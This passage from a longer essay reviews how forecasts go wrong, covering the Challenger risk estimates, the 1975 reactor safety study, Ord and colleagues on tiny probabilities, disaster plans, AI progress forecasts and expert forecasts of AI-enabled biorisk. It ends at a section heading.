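Friedman tested whether the wording of the questions could have caused this. For example, he asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Since both can't be true, the two average answers should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such questions, the totals averaged 110%, and 244 exceeded 100%. Officials tended to favour whichever version they were asked about. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to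 imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

This bias can produce either optimism or alarm. Suppose two countries are close to war and each has a 50% chance of winning. If each government asks its generals whether they will win and hears 55%, both will be a little too willing to fight. If each also asks its spies whether the enemy is building a secret weapon, both will hear a figure that is too high, and war will seem both more necessary and more winnable. Friedman suggests that the bias may help cause both wartime optimism and inflated estimates of threats, but his surveys don't show how much it has contributed to any actual war.

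The direction of an error may also depend on how the question is worded. An expert asked directly for the chance of a catastrophe might give a higher figure than their estimate of the chance of avoiding one would imply.

American officials made both kinds of mistake about Iraq. In 2002, intelligence analysts concluded that Saddam Hussein was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks the analysts may have been more likely to make this error because they asked whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons instead of what the tubes might be for. Senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of an invasion. They assumed the American military could easily stabilise the country once it had removed Saddam.

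Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the White House budget director said the war would cost tens of billions of dollars. In later official accounts, the cost was many hundreds of billions. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said he doubted the war would last six months, but American troops stayed for more than eight years. Baghdad fell within weeks, so the officials were roughly right about the invasion, which they had planned in detail, but they were badly wrong about the occupation that followed. It is hard to say how much of this was honest error, because an administration that wants public support for a war has a reason to give low figures.

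### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher estimates and NASA's managers gave the lowest. Feynman noted that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

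Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. NASA's managers put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The manufacturer's engineers were much closer to the managers than to the consultant, so technical knowledge did not guarantee a cautious estimate.

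NASA had data from a safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the record came from unmanned rockets. They treated the need for reliability as evidence of it, arguing that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

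The managers also took earlier successes as evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight. All 24 flights were almost certain to succeed if the risk on each was 1 in 100,000, as the managers claimed, but there was still a 79% chance of this if the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated. The safe flights were therefore only weak evidence for the managers' figure over the engineers'.

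Those flights had produced a warning, because hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the solid rockets. On one flight the erosion went a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a bridge's normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

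NASA engineers recalculated the risk of each Space Shuttle flight using what they had learned in thirty years. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the recalculated risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. Earlier analyses had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. By its estimate, the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time.

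The hindsight figures may be somewhat too high. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been only about 12%. Even so, two of the Shuttle's 135 flights killed their crews, a rate far closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'.

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. It fell substantially only after accidents had revealed them. Changes made for other reasons could also raise the risk. To comply with a workplace safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external fuel tank. More debris of the kind that destroyed Columbia in 2003 then struck the orbiter, and according to Benjamin and colleagues, the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

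Feynman could not tell whether the managers believed their own figures. NASA had a reason to want low estimates of risk, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, it assured the public in 1981 that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747. It had also learned to distrust pessimistic calculations. One analysis had given the Apollo programme less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers could do great harm and discontinued the work, and astronauts then landed on the moon six times. The Apollo forecast was much too pessimistic, and it helped to discredit methods that might have shown that the managers were far too optimistic about the Shuttle. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes a former head of reliability at NASA as saying "Statistics don't count for anything," and argues that the agency's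 resistance to such analysis contributed to the accident.

### The 1975 reactor safety study

Nuclear regulators were more willing to calculate risks. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its first full estimate of the risk from American reactors, after three years of work by sixty people led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had to estimate the risk because American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown. That record proved little, since even if the risk were as high as 1 in 67 per reactor-year, there would be a 5% chance of no meltdown in 200 reactor-years.

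In the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), Rasmussen's team traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and combined their probabilities. They estimated that an American's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for road accidents. They thought their accident probabilities might be wrong by about a factor of five in either direction.

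After a congressman questioned the study, the NRC appointed a group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, to review it. Lewis's group praised the method but could not determine whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the margins of error were "greatly understated". The data were often inadequate, and the study's team had no good way to calculate the risk that a single cause, such as a fire, would disable several safety systems at once. In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings and announced that it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable (NRC, 1979). About ten weeks later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

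Lewis's group found overprecision in the Reactor Safety Study but did not find bias. Some of the study's defenders agreed about the overprecision. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., drew on critiques published by the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

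Later accidents suggest that the estimate was too low, though the evidence is thin. Benjamin and colleagues count three core meltdowns (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. The 1975 study had predicted one per 20,000. At that rate, the chance of three or more meltdowns in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%. But the study was about American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Without Chernobyl there were two meltdowns, and the chance of at least two at the predicted rate is about 17%, which is too high to rule out bad luck.

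Benjamin and colleagues argue that the study's main weakness was what it left out. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked instruments that would have shown them what was wrong, which the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover. Only Fukushima came from a type of danger that analysts already recognised. Counting Fukushima alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's prediction, so its team may have estimated the risks it knew about fairly well.

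### When a calculated risk is very small

Analysts can widen their margins only for errors they know about. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) show in *Probing the Improbable* that unnoticed mistakes matter most when the calculated risk is tiny.

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the report has estimated P(X | A), the probability of X given A. A decision-maker needs P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound:

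P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, and the report's own figure adds only one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The total would still be about one in a million if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

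The chance that the report has a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite studies suggesting that hospitals give the wrong dose 1% to 2% of the time they administer a drug, even though a patient's life may depend on getting it right.

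Physicists have also made such mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. The actual figure was fifteen million, because their model left out reactions in one form of lithium. The fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

Another error concerned a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions in space without visible harm. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning that the physicists had missed. Nobody would be alive to observe a world that such a collision had destroyed,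 so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than the physicists had assumed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and arrived at an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. Their result supported the physicists' conclusion, although the original argument for it had been unsound.

The same formula shows why NASA's managers should not have relied on their figure for the Shuttle. If there was a 10% chance that their reasoning was wrong, and the risk in that case was 1 in 50, the overall risk would have been about 1 in 500, two hundred times what they claimed.

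The formula's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. An error in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If they had put that chance at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in their example would have been about two in a billion, only twice the report's figure. For the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, they thought it would be overly bold to put that chance below 0.15% without a substantive argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had worked on the collider's safety case spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The collider has since run for years without harm, but everyone in the dispute would have expected that, including someone who thought the risk was one in a million.

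Another objection is that correcting an unknown error could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They accept that the reverse holds for very high estimates. If a calculation puts the probability of disaster at 99.9%, but there is a 5% chance that the calculation is flawed and the true probability is 20%, the overall probability falls to about 96%. For mid-range estimates, the correction may be trivial. Their argument is a reason to distrust very low or very high probabilities, but it does not support raising every estimate of danger.

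They recommend using several independent arguments. If two arguments for safety each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Physicists took a similar approach to the safety of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. They argued that tiny black holes would evaporate at once, and that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge. If both claims were wrong, they argued, such black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

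### Plans for response and recovery

After an accident, officials' early estimates of its severity and the repair time can be much too low. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig left an oil well leaking at the bottom of the Gulf of Mexico. In the first weeks, BP and the US government told the public that the well was leaking a few thousand barrels a day. Government scientists later estimated the flow at more than ten times as much. A leak that deep is difficult to measure, but BP also faced fines based on the amount of oil spilled. It later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by giving it false information about the flow.

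The estimated cost of the Fukushima disaster rose more slowly. Between 2013 and 2016, the Japanese government roughly doubled its estimate for compensating residents, cleaning up the land and dismantling the reactors, and it has raised the figure again since. Much of the increase was for dismantling. Planners often underestimate the cost of large projects even when there are many precedents. The engineers at Fukushima had almost none, and they had to budget for removing melted fuel that they could not yet properly inspect.

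The sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans to control disasters that nobody knows how to control. His examples include plans for cleaning up a very large oil spill in open water, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, and protecting the population in a nuclear war. The planners had little relevant experience, so they borrowed from situations they did understand. For example, a company that has cleaned up small spills in a harbour may plan for a spill a thousand times larger as if more boats would be enough.

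Clarke argues that such plans are still useful to the organisations that write them, because they reassure regulators and the public that somebody is in control. This makes them hard to classify as either honest error or strategic misrepresentation. The people who write them may believe them, but nobody has much reason to test them. BP's response plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which live in the Arctic, among the animals that a spill might affect, so apparently nobody had read it expecting to have to use it.

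A plan for an unprecedented disaster is not necessarily a fantasy. Readers can check whether anyone has tried its parts under realistic conditions, and whether its authors say which parts they could not try.

### Worst cases that did not happen

Officials can also prepare for far more harm than occurs. In July 2009, the British government told hospitals and local authorities that a reasonable worst case for the new swine flu was tens of thousands of deaths in the United Kingdom. By the time the pandemic ended in 2010, the flu had killed hundreds of people there.

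The figure would have been about a hundred times too high as a forecast, but a worst case for planning is meant to describe more harm than the outbreak will probably cause. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a new virus will kill 60,000 people and a 95% chance that it will kill 1,000. The most likely toll is 1,000 and the average is 3,950, but a hospital that wants to be ready in more than 95 outbreaks out of 100 has to plan for 60,000. If the officials are well calibrated, that plan will look excessive in 95 outbreaks out of 100, so a mild outbreak is poor evidence that they exaggerated.

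But the same reasoning could excuse any false alarm unless the officials say how likely they think the worst case is. Without probabilities, nobody can check their worst cases against a series of outcomes to see whether they are too high. Readers may also mistake the worst case for a prediction. Rasmussen's team had made a similar complaint about earlier reactor studies, which deliberately maximised the possible consequences of an accident and led people to expect worse than the team thought likely. A government that publishes both a central estimate and a worst case, with a probability for each, gives hospital managers and worried parents the numbers they each need.

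## Forecasts of how fast AI would advance

A safeguard has to be ready before the capability it guards against, so an error in forecasting when that capability will arrive changes the time left for safety work. Early AI forecasters often expected advances too soon. In the past few years, most forecasters have expected them too late.

### Early predictions and the people who made them

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often expected it 15 to 25 years after they were writing. The experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked much like the ones that had already failed.

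*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, attributes part of the problem to who becomes an expert. People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, and those who expect human-level machines soon are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. In one dataset of predictions, the typical AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the typical AI researcher outside AGI, whose date was several decades earlier than other people's. Most published predictions came from these two groups, so AI Impacts concluded that the published predictions were probably decades too early.

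AI Impacts also admitted that expertise could explain the gap. AGI researchers might have named earlier dates because they knew more, in which case it would be right to trust them. The gap would look the same either way, so it couldn't show whether expertise was the cause.

A better test compares experts' forecasts with what happened. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* did this for a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts, using twelve milestones such as writing a high school history essay. The experts' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for the other six. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would by then beat people at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not. A calibrated panel should expect about one such miss in twelve, so the experts showed neither bias nor overprecision on these questions.

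The most influential forecast of the early 2020s now looks too late. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then projected that developers would have that much in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was close on how much money companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Her main mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She expected their efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets from each unit of computation, to grow by about 30% a year, but later data put the growth at about 200%.

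That error compounds. After five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 243. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other, and her main source measured progress on an image recognition task that had become easy. Nobody can check her forecast date yet, and Astral Codex Ten calls it twenty years too late compared with what forecasters believe now. But researchers have since measured the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and her estimate of it was much too low.

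### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI or climate change, and superforecasters, chosen for their strong records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

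Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on benchmarks, standard tests developers use to compare AI systems.

| Result that occurred | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
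| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on these questions, although the superforecasters had better forecasting records. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, which suggests that they don't simply distrust claims about new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

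The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. This result partly fits AI Impacts' argument, since specialists do seem more optimistic about their subjects than outsiders are. But whether that optimism is a bias depends on how fast the field actually advances, and AI advanced faster than even the experts expected.

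Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, though it did not beat trend extrapolation.

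The no-change rule did well overall, but it must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose by more than people expected. A rule can therefore look accurate on a mixed set of questions and still fail on the ones that matter for AI policy.

### Surveys and panels since the tournament

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest round. Researchers answered that round in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026, when it was well out of date. A government that had timed its safety research to finish by 2059 would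 have lost 17 years of preparation by the end of 2024, because the forecast had moved to 2042.

Repeated revisions in one direction suggest bias, because a good forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. But three revisions in a row toward earlier dates would happen one time in eight if both directions were equally likely, and 12 of the 19 years of movement came in a single revision, just after the release of ChatGPT. The people answering also changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 738 participants in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and the latest round had 1,580.

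Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to the latest round replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. If company researchers expect faster progress than academics, including more of them would have given an even earlier date.

The wording of the question affects the forecast more than any of these revisions. When the survey asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer about tasks. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so one would expect the two dates to be close. AI Impacts does not know why they are so far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND drafted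 mainly by language models under human direction, notes that the framing of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The surveys are better evidence of a change in researchers' expectations than of the right date.

Some milestones are concrete enough to check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey were more doubtful, and their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow.

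Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, cautions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that formal validation of the proof could take several years. If the proof holds, the AI researchers' median date was 28 years too late. The expert panel's forecast is harder to fault, because a 60% chance by 2040 includes some chance of a solution in 2026. Todd expected rapid progress, but had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

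Todd compared forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of results. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. His own forecasts, which he made for the expert panel, were among the more optimistic, but some were still far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but it had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

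Forecasters also underestimated how much money AI companies would make. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a survey taken in April and May 2026, both the panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

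Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and their forecasts were not consistently too low. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also about right on a test of AI research tasks. They were somewhat low on simple computer tasks, where they predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%, and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, where they predicted 88% and the best score was 81%.

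These respondents forecast only about a year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead. If a trend is faster than expected, the error in a forecast has less time to grow over one year than over three. This difference matters for policy because a large safety programme or a new law usually takes longer than a year.

### Forecasters who expected even faster progress

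In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. Its many numerical predictions make it easier to grade than most scenarios. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, estimated in February 2026 that the predicted quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, changes that take 13 months in the scenario take 20 months in reality. By July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75%.

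Individual measures varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. AI's help to AI researchers was behind schedule, partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of how much it helped at the start.

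As Todd points out, AI 2027 described the course of events its forecasters thought most likely, and their median forecasts were later. The single most likely date can fall before the median, as it can with the duration of a job, so slower progress than in the scenario does not mean that the forecasters were biased.

The group's later forecasts have varied considerably. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. He and his colleagues relied heavily on METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They had come to think this horizon was doubling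 about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

Such changes have a large effect on the date. If the horizon has to double ten more times, that takes 55 months at five and a half months per doubling, and 40 months at four. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves another six months. Together the two changes bring the date forward by 21 months in this simplified calculation. Nobody has observed an automated coder to check what horizon it needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this a huge weakness of the method in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and began using other evidence as well.

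The largest change came in November 2026, after four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself had caused most of the increase. If that is right, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although it was behind schedule in February. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher", which would let a company do without human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

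That is a big revision to base on one report that outsiders cannot properly check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks people should already have moved their forecast dates earlier, but that some are now overreacting.

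Leaders of AI companies have mostly predicted advances too early. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that treating their forecasts of six months as six to eighteen months would have worked well. An error of a year is small compared with those of some surveys, which may have been wrong by decades. But on a six-month forecast, it is a delay of up to 200%, which would be very bad for a bridge or railway project.

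AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, counts three AI leaders' forecasts for 2025 as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would become smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce. But the site picks the most prominent predictions and had settled only five by September 2026, so it cannot establish how often leaders are wrong. Other forecasts remain open, including Amodei's prediction, quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

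The planning fallacy would produce much the same pattern. Company leaders forecast their own companies' work and expected it too soon, while most other forecasters judged other people's work and allowed too much time. But leaders also benefit when early forecasts excite investors, and AI 2027's forecasts were too early even though they were about other people's work. The evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations.

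### How much the misses prove

Many of the misses have the same cause. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose scores on a set of benchmarks had been rising by 10 points a year and then began rising by 20. A forecaster who expected 15 would be too low on every benchmark if the new trend continued, but all of those misses would come from one reasonable mistake.

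If the four AI results in the tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur. The chance could be much higher if the results shared a cause. Suppose a superforecaster thought there was a 10% chance that AI would speed up, that all four results would follow if it did, and that none would if it didn't. She would give each result a 10% chance, and the chance of all four would also be 10%. A calibrated forecaster would be unlucky to get that outcome, but it wouldn't be astonishing. The four results still suggest that the superforecasters underestimated AI, but much less strongly than the 1 in 32,000 figure implies.

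Todd also admits to a mistake about the shape of the trend, which was not a matter of luck. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points rather than as a doubling. Someone who expects two more points each time will predict 10% after three further steps, but if the score keeps doubling it will reach 32%. The error starts small and grows quickly, so forecasts made while a benchmark is still very hard are especially likely to be too low. Doubling has to stop as a score approaches 100%, but the forecast has usually failed by then.

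Checking forecasts before their predicted dates can also exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. If calibrated experts give a median date of 2040 for each of a hundred milestones, about half should arrive earlier and half later. Anyone who checks in 2026 will find a few that arrived early and none that arrived late, because 2040 has not yet passed. The comparison with the AI researchers' 2054 date for a great mathematical problem has this flaw. Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid it, and they produced most of the tournament's AI results and Epoch AI's benchmark results. This better evidence shows that forecasters underestimated AI in the tournament but were roughly right when forecasting a year ahead.

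Benchmark scores may also overstate what AI can do in practice, because benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much real work is untidy. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's published data on its own research work. In that data, the length of real task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart implied. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so both findings could be correct.

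Forecasts of AI's wider economic effects have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. Moving every AI forecast earlier because of the benchmark results would have made the economic ones worse. The correction needed for safety planning therefore depends on the danger. A system may be dangerous as soon as it can find flaws in software, whereas mass unemployment would require thousands of employers to change how they work.

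Individual forecasters have also been too sure of themselves, whether they expected fast or slow progress. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer to questions about AI. One question was what share of participants the best system would beat in a programming contest by 2027. Readers' ranges were so narrow, and so far apart, that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them. This shows overprecision even before the answer is known, because about 90% of the ranges should contain it. Carlini found the same problem on all his questions, both among readers who expected AGI soon and among those who did not.

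Moving experts' dates for dangerous capabilities several years earlier would have improved most forecasts made in 2022. If a government did the same to newer forecasts, it would count the same evidence twice, because forecasters have seen the same record and have been moving their own dates. Todd believes that he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025, and the AI Futures Project repeatedly moved its dates earlier during 2026. A forecast that hasn't changed since 2022 probably needs the correction, but one moved to 2027 after the forecaster read METR's report may need no correction, or may need to be moved later.

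## Forecasts of harm from AI and of the difficulty of containing it

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's capabilities, but they didn't necessarily underestimate the harm it would cause, because harm also depends on who uses a system, what else those people need, and who tries to stop them. The best comparison so far comes from biology. AI matched leading virologists on a test years before most experts expected, but novices with AI's help did far worse in a laboratory than forecasters had predicted.

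### A milestone that came early

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The median expert put the risk at 0.3%.

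The researchers then asked how the risk would change if AI had certain abilities by early 2026. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. The median expert thought the risk would then be 1.5%, five times as high. The generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But when the researchers and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared the two, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had probably also reached a second listed ability, answering long questions about biological threats.

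An expert who put the risk at 1.5% if the ability arrived in time, and at 0.3% overall, must have given the ability at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. These figures are group medians, so they may not describe any one expert. But anyone who held both estimates should have raised the overall one well above 0.3% on learning the test result.

The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI allowed half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. They lowered their estimate to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented people from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. By those estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Nobody has been able to check that forecast, and it assumes the safeguards work.

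### A trial that fell short of the forecasts

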